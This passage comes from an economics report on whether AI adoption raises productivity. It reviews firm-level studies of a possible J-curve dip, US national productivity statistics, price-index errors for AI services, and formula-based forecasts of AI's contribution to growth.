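| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang fitted a simple model to the autocomplete column, in which people at each stage combine the previous stage's output with their own effort. With their estimates, if one stage produces G times as much as before, the next produces this many times as much:

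(0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Developers changed 3.28 times as many lines of code, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files and, four stages later, 1.09 times as many releases. Measured releases rose by a factor of 1.10. In this model, even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the model holds people's effort at the later stages fixed. Supervised agents have already exceeded that limit, which suggests they help with more than writing code. The gap between gains on tasks and gains in finished products may therefore narrow as agents take over more stages.

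The model is rough, and the evidence for the shrinkage is uneven. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's supervised agent. In the randomised Copilot trials, pull requests rose more than commits (26% against 14%), the reverse of the pattern in the table, though both estimates are imprecise.

More releases do not guarantee more use. Before the spring of 2025, developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month. In April 2026 they released about 100,000, yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to discover them. Either way, work on an app that hardly anyone uses adds to hours worked but adds almost nothing to the value of output.

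Imas summarises two studies that measured business results directly. In the first, access to a GPT-4 assistant had no significant average effect on revenue or profits over five months among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who were struggling did 8% to 10% worse. In the second, a set of seven field experiments, customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions by 2%. When a chatbot answers shoppers directly, few later steps can hold up the gain, though some of the extra sales may have come from competitors.

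## What company records show after adoption

Company accounts cover the whole business, so they can show whether faster tasks turn into better results. The best evidence of a J-curve in such records comes from American manufacturers. Those that adopted AI by 2017 first became about 2% less productive, and the survivors then grew slightly faster than other firms. But they used industrial AI, such as machine vision and forecasting software, nearly all of it before ChatGPT. The evidence on generative AI is thinner, and none of it shows a clear fall followed by a rise.

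### How to tell a J-curve from other patterns

Firms choose whether and when to adopt AI, and the choice often depends on how well they are already doing. The made-up figures below compare, in per cent, adopters' productivity with that of similar firms without AI. AI affects productivity only in the J-curve case.

| | Two years before | One year before | Year of adoption | One year after | Three years after |
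|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-curve | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | +4 |
| Better firms adopt first | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Setback and recovery | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If better firms adopt AI first, a comparison that covers only the years after adoption shows a 4% gain that may not come from AI. If firms turn to AI after a bad year, their recovery can look like a benefit of AI. Labour economists see the same problem in studies of job training, because people often enrol just after their earnings have fallen, and many would have earned more the next year without the course. Researchers therefore need records from before adoption, which should show a steady gap between adopters and other firms.

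Closures can also distort comparisons between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't. Suppose ten firms adopt AI. Over four years, six grow by 5% and four shrink by 10%, and three of those four then close. The seven remaining firms grew by 2.9% on average, while the original ten shrank by 1%. Firms without AI close too, so this distorts the comparison only if struggling adopters are more likely to close than other struggling firms.

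Researchers also need to know when each firm adopted AI, and few records contain that date. *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?* (Hainsworth, 2023) uses data on 457 British businesses that show only whether each used AI in 2019. Hainsworth assumed that those that did had used it since 2015. Under that assumption, comparing a firm with itself over time reveals little or nothing about the effect of AI. Hainsworth found no significant effect on output per worker, but this is weak evidence either way.

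### Factories that adopted industrial AI

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of US Census Bureau data. The first is the compulsory 2021 factory survey behind the paper's adoption figures. It asked about management and about systems that learn from their surroundings, used for jobs such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. The second compares about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and tax records show those firms' growth through 2021.

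McElheran and colleagues scored each plant's AI use on an index. Without any adjustments, plants with more AI produced more, but that link disappeared when the researchers compared plants of similar size in the same industry. When they also allowed for management, age and equipment, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ) in the index was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP). That estimate is only just statistically significant.

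This result can't be explained by more productive plants adopting AI first, because that would have raised the estimate. In their companion paper on adoption, McElheran and colleagues found that earlier productivity did not predict AI use. If anything, plants with lower output per worker in 2019 used more AI in 2021, so part of the gap may have existed before they adopted AI.

With data for both 2012 and 2017, each firm can be compared with itself. Firms that took up more AI over those five years became about 2% less productive relative to other firms. This assumes that hardly any firm used AI in 2012, which is reasonable. But data from only two dates can't show whether the adopters were already falling behind before they started using AI.

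### The 44% estimate

McElheran and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in a plant's AI index lowers its TFP by 44%. They use an instrumental variable, something that changes a plant's use of AI but affects its productivity in no other way. Their instrument is managers' answers about what had held back AI at their plant. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their log output per worker was about 0.064 lower. If AI is the only reason for that gap, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index lowers log output per worker by 0.064 / 0.083, or 0.77, which is a fall of 54%. The TFP estimate uses the same method.

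This estimate applies to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise. They made up about 3% of the sample and were much less digitised than average, so the estimate does not describe a typical factory. The 95% interval runs from about 13% to 65%. Taken literally, the method also implies that one standard deviation more AI would cost the average plant its entire annual profit of $11 million.

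The method also magnifies small errors about twelvefold. Managers who name a lack of expertise may have looked into AI more carefully, and may run better plants. If their plants were 1% more productive for that reason, the estimate would show an 11% loss from AI even if AI had no effect.

McElheran and colleagues checked for this in two groups where expertise made no difference to AI use: workshops that make small custom orders, and firms with a single plant. Output per worker hardly differed with expertise in either group, as expected if the method is sound, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the one in the full sample. The negative sign is credible because the other methods agree with it, though the size of the estimate is not a good guide to effects outside that 3%.

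Some accounts of the study give a loss of 60 percentage points, the figure McElheran and colleagues used in an April 2025 draft. This is probably the same estimate in different units, since a fall of 0.59 in logs equals 44%.

### Why older plants lost more

The losses were concentrated in older businesses. By the instrumental method, plants more than 25 years old lost 68% of their TFP, and younger plants had no clear loss. These estimates have the same weaknesses as the 44% figure, but the comparison of firms between 2012 and 2017 shows a similar, weaker pattern. Its estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years gained from AI, while a 50-year-old firm lost about 4%. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less.

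McElheran and colleagues trace much of the difference to management. Many American factories keep little stock between stages of production, so problems show up quickly, and rely on workers who know the production targets and regularly review performance figures. Older plants that adopted AI dropped some of these practices. The researchers combined the size of this drop with outside estimates of how much such practices raise productivity, including one from an experiment in Indian factories. By this rough calculation, the lost practices explain about half of the older plants' fall in TFP. In the April draft, the share was a third.

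Plants with more AI also had more half-finished goods on hand, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer workers. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the plants did perform worse for a while, and that the fall is not mainly an accounting error. The management results support them, because these older plants were losing intangible capital they already had, while in the accounting version of the J-curve firms are building it.

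A company's total loss may be smaller than the loss at its AI-using plants. Plants without AI had about 40% higher output per worker when other plants in the same company used it. That estimate comes from the same instrumental method, so its size deserves the same caution.

### Whether the survivors recovered

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster through 2021. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew 0.8% more, revenue 0.5% more and output per worker 0.3% more. Among the youngest firms, the gain in output per worker was about 2%. Total manufacturing employment fell 1.5% over the same period.

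The average firm recovered very slowly, since a gain of 0.3% makes up less than a fifth of a 2% loss. The comparison is rough, because the loss is in TFP and the gain is in revenue per worker, and growth may have sped up later. But it suggests the average adopter was still behind in 2021, at least four years after it started adopting AI. That is longer than the 24 to 42 months that *The AI Transformation Gap Index* assumes.

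The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects could be less positive than their estimates. They do not know the exact year each firm adopted AI, so they can't say when the average firm stopped losing ground.

### Large listed companies

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 510 of America's largest listed companies from 2016 to 2025. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the paragraphs about AI in each company's annual report to the securities regulator from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they use AI in production and expect a financial result.

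They then compared each company with itself over time:

| AI score | Net profit margin, compared with a score of 1 | Revenue per employee, compared with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, exploring | 1.1 points lower | 4% lower |
| 3, pilot | 1.7 points lower | 5% lower |
| 4, in production | 2.8 points higher | 3% lower |
| 5, deeply integrated | 5.7 points higher | 3% lower |

Yu and colleagues describe the profit results as a J-curve, but their evidence is stronger for the gain from deep use than for the initial dip. The fall in margins is statistically significant only for companies outside the technology sector at the pilot stage, where it is 2.7 points. It is no longer significant when the researchers compare companies only with others in the same sector and year. The gain from deep use remains significant in that comparison, but outside technology it is based on only 19 companies.

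Revenue per employee, however, fell significantly at the early stages of AI adoption, according to estimates by Yu and colleagues. At the later stages, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. Companies may have recovered to where they started, but nothing suggests that they went further, so Yu and colleagues are right to report no meaningful productivity gain from AI.

Margins can rise without productivity rising if a company cuts other costs or raises prices. Profitable companies may also have more money to spend on AI and more reason to advertise it. Yu and colleagues state that their results are correlations.

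The scores depend on what companies choose to write. Amazon scored 1 until 2018, although it had been selling its Alexa voice assistant for years. The restaurant chain Chipotle scored 4 in 2018 and 1 from 2020 to 2024, more likely because its reports changed than because it removed all its AI. Across industries, the scores match adoption rates from the Census Bureau and Ramp well, but the estimates depend on the scores tracking each company accurately from year to year, which this match doesn't show.

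The sample also favours companies that did well. For example, the study includes Airbnb's results from 2020, although Airbnb didn't join the S&P 500 until September 2023. Companies included because they later grew large are likely to show rising profits in the same years that they wrote more about AI.

Even perfect scores would measure how deeply a company uses AI, not how long it has used it. A company can stay at the pilot stage for years, and most banks and insurers were at that stage in 2025. So the results can't show how long a dip lasts, or whether the companies now in pilots will ever reach the stage where margins are higher.

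### Banks that declined before they adopted

In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) reports that generative AI lowered American banks' return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) by 4.28 percentage points. The average bank earned 10.8%, so this would cut its profits by about two fifths. Kikuchi calls the drop an implementation cost and interprets it as the bottom of a J-curve.

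The data cover 809 banks, but this estimate compares 10 adopters with 36 other banks. A bank counts as an adopter from the first quarter during 2023 in which its filings used any term on a set list. The list includes "ChatGPT" but also "digital transformation", a term banks used long before generative AI.

The larger problem is that adopters' return on equity was already falling before they mentioned AI, according to Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter comparison with other banks. Their return on equity was about 3.1 points behind in the quarter just before the first mention, and improved by 1.9 points in the quarter of the mention. Return on assets went from 0.10 points behind to 0.30 points ahead.

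A J-curve would show a steady gap before adoption, then a fall and a later rise. Kikuchi suggests that banks were spending on preparations before they mentioned AI in public. But for a bank that first mentioned AI in early 2023, most of the decline came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A first mention in a filing is also unlikely to raise profits within the same quarter.

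Other events could explain the losses. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. After that failure, many smaller banks had to pay more to keep their depositors. Kikuchi found a larger loss at smaller banks (5.17 points) than at large ones (1.29). If the ten adopters were more exposed to these events than the comparison banks, the estimated effect of AI would include losses that these events caused.

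The study's own results also conflict. Its main estimate shows adopters' return on assets 0.46 points lower on average after adoption, but its quarterly figures show an increase in the first quarter and a recovery. Until someone reconciles these results, the study can't be used as evidence of a J-curve or of a fall in returns of any particular size.

### Exposure instead of adoption

Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, proposes a way around the problem that firms choose whether and when to adopt AI. The method scores each firm's exposure to generative AI by the share of its payroll that, before November 2022, went to occupations whose tasks the technology can do. It then compares changes in productivity at more and less exposed firms in the same industry. Firms could not have chosen their earlier mix of jobs in response to ChatGPT, and its release gives every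 firm the same starting date.

Agyekum's main question is whether each extra unit of exposure or use brings a smaller gain than the last. Exposure affects a firm's productivity only if the firm adopts, so the effect on a group of firms is the share that adopt times the average gain per adopter. The second factor can stay constant while the total flattens:

| Exposure of the group | Share that adopt | Gain per adopter | Average gain in the group |
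|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Medium | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| High | 35% | 4% | 1.4% |

In these made-up figures, the gain rises by 0.4 points and then by 0.2, although AI is equally useful to every adopter. Dividing each rise by the rise in adoption (0.4 / 0.10 and 0.2 / 0.05) recovers the 4% in both cases. This works only if exposure affects productivity through adoption alone. After the pandemic, for example, demand for digital services could have changed most at the firms with the most exposed staff.

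So far Agyekum has tested the method only on simulated data for 20,000 firms, so the paper contains no evidence on whether real returns diminish. When Agyekum built diminishing returns into the simulation, the method detected them 93% of the time. The simulation also showed that with only about 40 industries, a common test for earlier trends often detects trends that don't exist, which could lead a researcher to reject a sound study. Agyekum plans to apply the method to Statistics Canada's confidential business records and to test whether gains dip after adoption before they rise and level off.

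### Pay and hours in Denmark

The Danish study of 25,000 workers, which found no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, also covers their workplaces. The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, linked surveys from late 2023 and 2024 to official records for 7,000 workplaces. It covered workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect. Government records of pay and hours avoid the errors people make when they estimate how much time they have saved.

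In the 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard again report no measurable change in pay or hours for workers or workplaces, although most employers in these occupations have introduced chatbots in some form. They do find some movement between occupations, which RFBerlin, in its summary of the same title, connects to the idea that AI may help people move into better-paid jobs.

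These results rule out large early job cuts at the workplaces that adopted chatbots. They are weaker evidence about a productivity dip, because the records don't include output. If a workplace produced 3% more or less with the same staff on the same pay, the study would find no effect.

### How deep the dip is and how long it lasts

| Study | Measure | Early fall | How long it lasted | Later gain |
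|---|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues, plants in 2021 | TFP | 1.33%, or 44% by the instrumental method | Unknown, one year of data | Not covered |
| McElheran and colleagues, firms from 2012 | TFP, then revenue per worker | About 2% by 2017 | Probably past 2021 for the average firm | 0.3% from 2017 to 2021, survivors only |
| Yu and colleagues | Net profit margin | 1 to 3 points | Unknown, scores measure depth of use | About 6 points with deep use |
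| Yu and colleagues | Revenue per employee | 4% to 5% | Unknown | None |
| Kikuchi | Return on equity | 4.28 points | Began before adoption | 1.9 points in the quarter of adoption |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Pay and hours | None | No dip in two years | None |

Some researchers find no dip. Gizchina's *AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026) describes a study of more than 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, with larger gains at medium-sized and large firms. McElheran and colleagues think estimates conflict partly because the samples differ. Their own data include many more small firms and plants than studies of large listed companies do.

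The 2% fall among manufacturers is the most believable estimate of a dip. Firms that use AI employed about 32% of American workers around the end of 2025. If they had all become 2% less productive, national output per worker would be about 0.6% lower. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that would take about 0.2 percentage points a year off productivity growth. The actual effect of generative AI is probably smaller, because most of these firms use it lightly and few have rebuilt their operations around it.

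## What national statistics show

An AI-related dip of 0.2 percentage points a year would be hard to find in American national statistics, because productivity growth has sped up since the pandemic. Economists disagree about whether AI helped. The timing of the pickup and the industry figures suggest that AI has contributed little so far. Official price indexes probably miss much of the fall in AI prices, but correcting them would add only about 0.1 percentage points to growth.

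### The pickup since 2019

*Productivity and Costs* (2026), released by the Bureau of Labor Statistics on 8 December, gives the latest official figures, which cover the third quarter of 2026. The table compares them with earlier periods for American business outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1950 to 1972 (David's figures, from 1998) | 3.1% |
| 1972 to 1988 (David's figures, from 1998) | 1.3% |
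| 1995 to 2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Whole period since early 1947 | 2.2% |

Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been if it had grown 1.5% a year after 2019. But the recent growth rate of 2.3% is close to the average since 1947, so it looks fast mainly compared with the 2010s.

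The third quarter of 2026 accounts for about half of the past year's 2.4% productivity growth. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% that quarter, or about 1.2% in three months, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Over the other three quarters, it grew at about 1.6% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 3.6% for the third quarter and raised the figure because newer data showed more output. Its November release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, also gave a lower figure for the whole year.

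Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown much more slowly than output per hour. It rose 0.8% in 2025. The San Francisco Fed adjusts TFP to remove the effect of firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. If a warehouse ships 5% more parcels in a busy month because people skip breaks, ordinary TFP rises but adjusted TFP does not. According to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adjusted TFP grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%.

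The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reports that output per hour and total factor productivity (TFP) moved together just after the pandemic and then separated. The paper suggests that firms have so far given workers better tools without becoming more efficient overall. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Syverson instead says that the recent pattern in output per hour also holds for TFP.

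### Whether the payoff has begun

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that productivity gains from AI had become visible. Ma (2026) explains his reasoning in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, yet the economy had kept growing, so each worker must have produced more. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He concluded that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase".

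The jobs revision explains little of that jump. The 403,000 jobs removed from the estimate are about 0.25% of roughly 160 million, so the revision raises output per worker by a quarter of a point at most. The 2.7% figure also looks high beside the Bureau's growth accounts for 2025, in which output rose 2.6% and labour input, which allows for skills as well as hours, rose 1.1%. Output per hour could have risen 2.7% only if hours fell slightly and the workforce became more than 1.1% more skilled in one year. Comparing the end of 2025 with the end of 2024 might give a higher figure than these yearly averages.

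Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better test of the harvest claim than output per hour. In the payoff phase of the J-curve, official TFP should grow quickly, but so far it hasn't. Rising output per hour with nearly flat TFP looks more like a period when firms are still investing, though the same pattern would appear if firms had bought more equipment and AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. Some of the evidence beyond the national totals came from a small group of "power users" who automate whole jobs with AI agents, while many businesses still use AI minimally. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told clients that same month that AI was not yet visible in employment, productivity or inflation figures. In March, Imas sided with Brynjolfsson and read the revised data as the first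 signs of gains from AI.

Carollo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, mainly because the pickup began before firms used generative AI widely. Their paper came out in November, but they finished most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. Syverson dates the start of the faster growth, about 2.2% a year, to mid-2022. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, when spending on AI was still tiny compared with the economy. Americans had begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing of the pickup better than AI does.

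The timing of the pickup doesn't rule out a later contribution from AI, which may have kept growth going after the original causes faded. Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the pickup lasts. The surveys imply a rough ceiling on AI's contribution of about a third of a point a year since late 2024, assuming workers turned all the time they say AI saves them into output. That is less than half of the 0.8-point difference between growth since 2019 and growth in the previous cycle.

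### Hiring and the data-centre boom

CSIS attributes the pickup to labour hoarding. It says firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and later let the numbers fall. If a firm that needs 100 people keeps 104 and then doesn't replace four who leave, output per worker rises 4% with no new technology and then stops rising.

CSIS found that industries that kept the most surplus staff through 2021 later slowed their growth in hours worked the most. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries did this or which had faster productivity growth through 2024, the last year with published industry detail. The data end two years after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show the effects of AI agents since then.

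CSIS reports that growth in output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 2013–19 to 2.4% since 2022. For hoarding to add the extra 1.1 points a year for three years, employers would have needed about 3% more staff than they could use in 2022, when many were struggling to fill vacancies. Hoarding probably explains some of the pickup but not all of it, and its effect should be fading by now.

CSIS also compares output with hours. In the technology boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity rose because hours fell faster than output. The latest official figures still look more like the years after those recessions, with output up 2.6% over the past year and hours up only 0.2%. In the third quarter alone, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% and hours did not change, which looks more like the 1990s.

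Economists at the San Francisco Fed are more hopeful about the 1990s comparison. Their statistical model estimates the chance that the economy is in a lasting period of high productivity growth. For the end of 2025, the chance was about 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on TFP. Output per hour also pulled ahead of TFP in mid-1996, when the internet boom was just beginning. When they gave the model only the data up to 1997, the results were similarly inconclusive, although a boom was under way. A boom could therefore look like this in its early years, but so could an investment surge that brought no lasting rise in productivity growth.

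Building data centres has added less to the economy than its size suggests, because the United States imports so much of the equipment. Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of the spending goes on imports, which do not add to American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former White House chief economist, uses the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the extra spending by people whose shares have gone up. He notes that this is only one model.

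Even if firms had met all that extra demand without adding an hour of work, output per hour would be only 0.6% higher, about a ninth of the gain over the pre-2020 trend. Demand from the AI boom therefore can't explain much of the pickup. Furman's estimate leaves out any gains from using AI. According to Imas, Furman had come to agree with Brynjolfsson by March that the productivity figures reflected a boost from AI. In November, Furman still saw the beginnings of a boost but called the signs debatable and "not large".

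### Which industries gained

The strongest sign of AI in the official data comes from the information sector, which includes software publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). Since 2010, this growth has averaged 7.68% a year in the sector and 1.22% in the whole economy.

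The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but in the blog's data each of them produced about four times the national average in early 2024, so the sector accounts for roughly 7% of inflation-adjusted output. It grew 6 points faster than usual, which would add about 0.4 points to national growth (0.07 × 6). That is a little under half of the amount by which national growth exceeded its average. The true contribution is probably somewhat smaller, because the sector's falling prices make its share of inflation-adjusted output larger than its share of actual spending.

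But the information sector sells AI as well as using it. Carollo and colleagues note that the companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A company that sells many more tokens with the same staff raises the sector's output per worker, even if none of its customers becomes more productive. New data centres also raise output per worker, because they need a lot of equipment and few people. Ma quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who sees rising output and falling employment in the technology industries as a sign that AI is contributing a lot. However, some of the job losses came from firms reversing their heavy hiring during the pandemic.

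Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the pickup in productivity growth since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but this explains little of the change in the national total. A Kansas City Fed bulletin (2026) ranks industries from the weakest contribution to the strongest and adds up their contributions one by one. The running total stays below zero until the industries included make up about 64% of the economy, so the remaining 36% produced the entire net gain.

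Syverson compared sectors over a longer period, 2019–25 against 2007–19. Sectors that adopted more AI contributed more to the pickup in productivity growth, but the link is weak and could be chance. Retail weakens it most, because few retailers use AI and yet their productivity sped up a lot. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong. Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it is inconvenient, and the retail result may be informative because it shows that something other than AI can produce a large gain.

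### How price indexes affect real output

Statisticians measure real output by dividing spending by a price index, called a deflator. If spending on AI doubles while its price halves, buyers get four times as much, but the statistics record only twice as much if the deflator shows no change in price.

The size of the error depends on how much of the economy AI services make up:

understated growth = AI's share of output × (true fall in log price − recorded fall in log price)

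Zhu estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by 0.51 a year in logs, while an index that follows only existing models would record a fall of 0.07. If AI services were 0.3% of output and people bought them for their own use, this gap of 0.44 would make official growth too low by about 0.13 percentage points a year (0.003 × 0.44). Without the benchmarks that may be contaminated, Zhu's lowest estimate of the price fall is 0.34, which would reduce the error to 0.08 points. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold annual fall would raise the error to about 0.75 points, but that rate follows the cheapest model at each performance level, and few customers always buy the cheapest.

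*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, gives an extreme case. Its quality-adjusted measure of AI output grew more than 2,500% in each of 2024 and 2025, as companies added data centres, chips improved and algorithms became more efficient. At a share of 0.3%, growth of 2,500% would add about one point a year to real output growth, measured in logs, which is more than the whole recent pickup. But the measure counts a tenfold gain in computing efficiency as ten times as much output, even if a customer gets only a slightly better answer to the same question.

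### Why the error mostly cancels for business customers

Most of the effect on GDP disappears when businesses buy the tokens to make something else. GDP counts value added, so the tokens are output for the AI company and a cost for its customer. Suppose a law firm sells $100 of advice a year to households and spends $10 on tokens. The next year, both amounts and the price of legal advice stay the same, but the true price of tokens falls 0.44 in logs, or 36%. The firm's $10 then buys as many tokens as $15.50 would have bought the year before.

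| Year 2, in year 1 prices | Deflator misses the price fall | Deflator is correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's output | $10.00 | $15.50 |
| Law firm's output | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Law firm's token costs | $10.00 | $15.50 |
| Law firm's value added | $90.00 | $84.50 |
| Total value added | $100.00 | $100.00 |

Both columns have the same total because the error lowers the AI company's output by as much as it raises the law firm's value added. If two thirds of AI sales in the earlier illustration went to businesses in this way, the error in national growth would shrink from 0.13 to about 0.04 points.

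The error does distort comparisons between industries. A deflator that misses the fall in AI prices makes AI sellers look less productive than they are and their customers look more productive. Growth in the information sector may therefore be faster than the official 13.7%, and some of the apparent gains in industries that use a lot of AI may have been made by their AI suppliers.

The error doesn't cancel out when households, governments or foreign customers buy the AI, because no other American business records the tokens as a cost. Nor does it cancel out when a company uses tokens to write software that statisticians count as investment. Brookings gives the example of an AI system that becomes twice as useful while its recorded cost stays the same. Statisticians often value such assets by what they cost to build, so they record no increase. The error also cancels out only if statisticians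 use the same price index for the seller's output and the buyer's costs.

### Why official software prices rose

Official price indexes can be badly wrong, as the one for consumer software shows. In the index that the Federal Reserve uses to track inflation, software prices had fallen about 5% a year for 25 years. From November 2025 to March 2026 they rose at an annual rate of 73%, or about 20% in four months. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) found in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* that this category makes up only 1.2% of the core index, which excludes food and energy, yet added two thirds of a percentage point to the core index's annual rate of 4.4%.

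Part of the rise came from products other than software. The agency that compiles the index has no separate price series for the software in this category, so it uses a consumer price index series that also covers flash drives and blank discs. Barbarino and colleagues found that the prices of popular flash drives had risen 69% since November because data centres were buying so much memory. These items account for between a tenth and a quarter of the rise, depending on their weight.

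The rest is harder to interpret because the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a matched-model index for software, with no explicit quality adjustment. This used to work fairly well because sellers discounted the old version of a program when a better one came out, and the discount reflected the improvement, but subscriptions have no old version to discount. If a company adds an AI assistant to its spreadsheet program and raises the monthly fee from $10 to $12, the index shows a 20% price rise, even if customers would have paid $5 for the assistant. The Richmond Fed makes the same point about AI features. Some of the higher fee may also pay for heavier use, because each request costs the seller money.

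Barbarino and colleagues estimated the missing improvement from 117 comparisons of benchmark scores between successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. In one scenario, adjusting for this and removing storage devices together offset well over half of the rise in the index. The effect on real output would still be small. Consumer software is roughly 0.7% of GDP, so if 60% of the 20% rise was an error, the level of real GDP was understated by about 0.08%.

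According to Zhu, Makridis and Brynjolfsson (2026) also propose using benchmark scores to adjust software price indexes, as an experimental measure. An index could then fall when models improve but their prices stay the same. But the result depends on an estimate of how much buyers would pay for each gain in score, and contaminated benchmarks can distort that estimate, as they may have done in Zhu's own index. Zhu thinks statistical agencies could already adjust prices this way, provided they publish the range of results from different methods.

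## Forecasts of how large the payoff is and when it comes

Forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to more than 2. Most economists use the same formula but disagree about its inputs, and newer evidence suggests that the lowest inputs are already out of date. The formula gives the total gain but not its timing, which depends on how much firms have to change to use AI and on whether future AI agents will need those changes at all.

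### The formula behind most forecasts

The economist Charles Hulten published the underlying theorem in 1978. It implies that when a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the task's share of GDP times the percentage fall in its cost. If billing customers is 2% of GDP and AI makes it a quarter cheaper, the people and equipment this frees can produce other goods and services worth about 0.5% of GDP. The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which freed workers find equally productive work, and is most accurate for small changes.

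For AI, economists usually split the calculation into four parts:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks AI could help with × share of those tasks where using AI pays × average labour cost saved × labour's share of the cost

Acemoglu (2025) used this formula in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, to argue that the gains would be modest. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used it with different inputs in *AI and Growth* and got a result ten times as large. The comparison below comes from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, updated in November 2026.

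| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

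On a log scale, the first input accounts for almost half of the difference and the second for a third. The first is also the hardest to settle. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study of whether a language model could greatly speed up each task, while the 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. Aghion and Bunel then treat a share of tasks as a share of GDP, which is reasonable only if the exposed tasks are spread fairly evenly across industries. Their estimates range from 0.07 points a year, with every input at the lowest value they found credible, to 1.24 with every input at the highest.

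The MIT comparison also includes three scenarios for 2030 by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, in a paper on Anthropic's website. The modest scenario adds 0.12 points a year and the substantial one adds 0.51. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60% of the cases where they could, and it cuts costs in those cases by 55%. That would add 2.1 points a year, more than twice TFP growth in 2025.

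### Which inputs newer evidence has overtaken

The most outdated figure is the 23%, which comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. They estimated that, at the prices of the time, AI would pay for itself in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Using the same figure for the next ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that costs fall 22% a year, the rate at which computing had been getting cheaper, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. If costs fell 50% a year, the share would reach about 80%.

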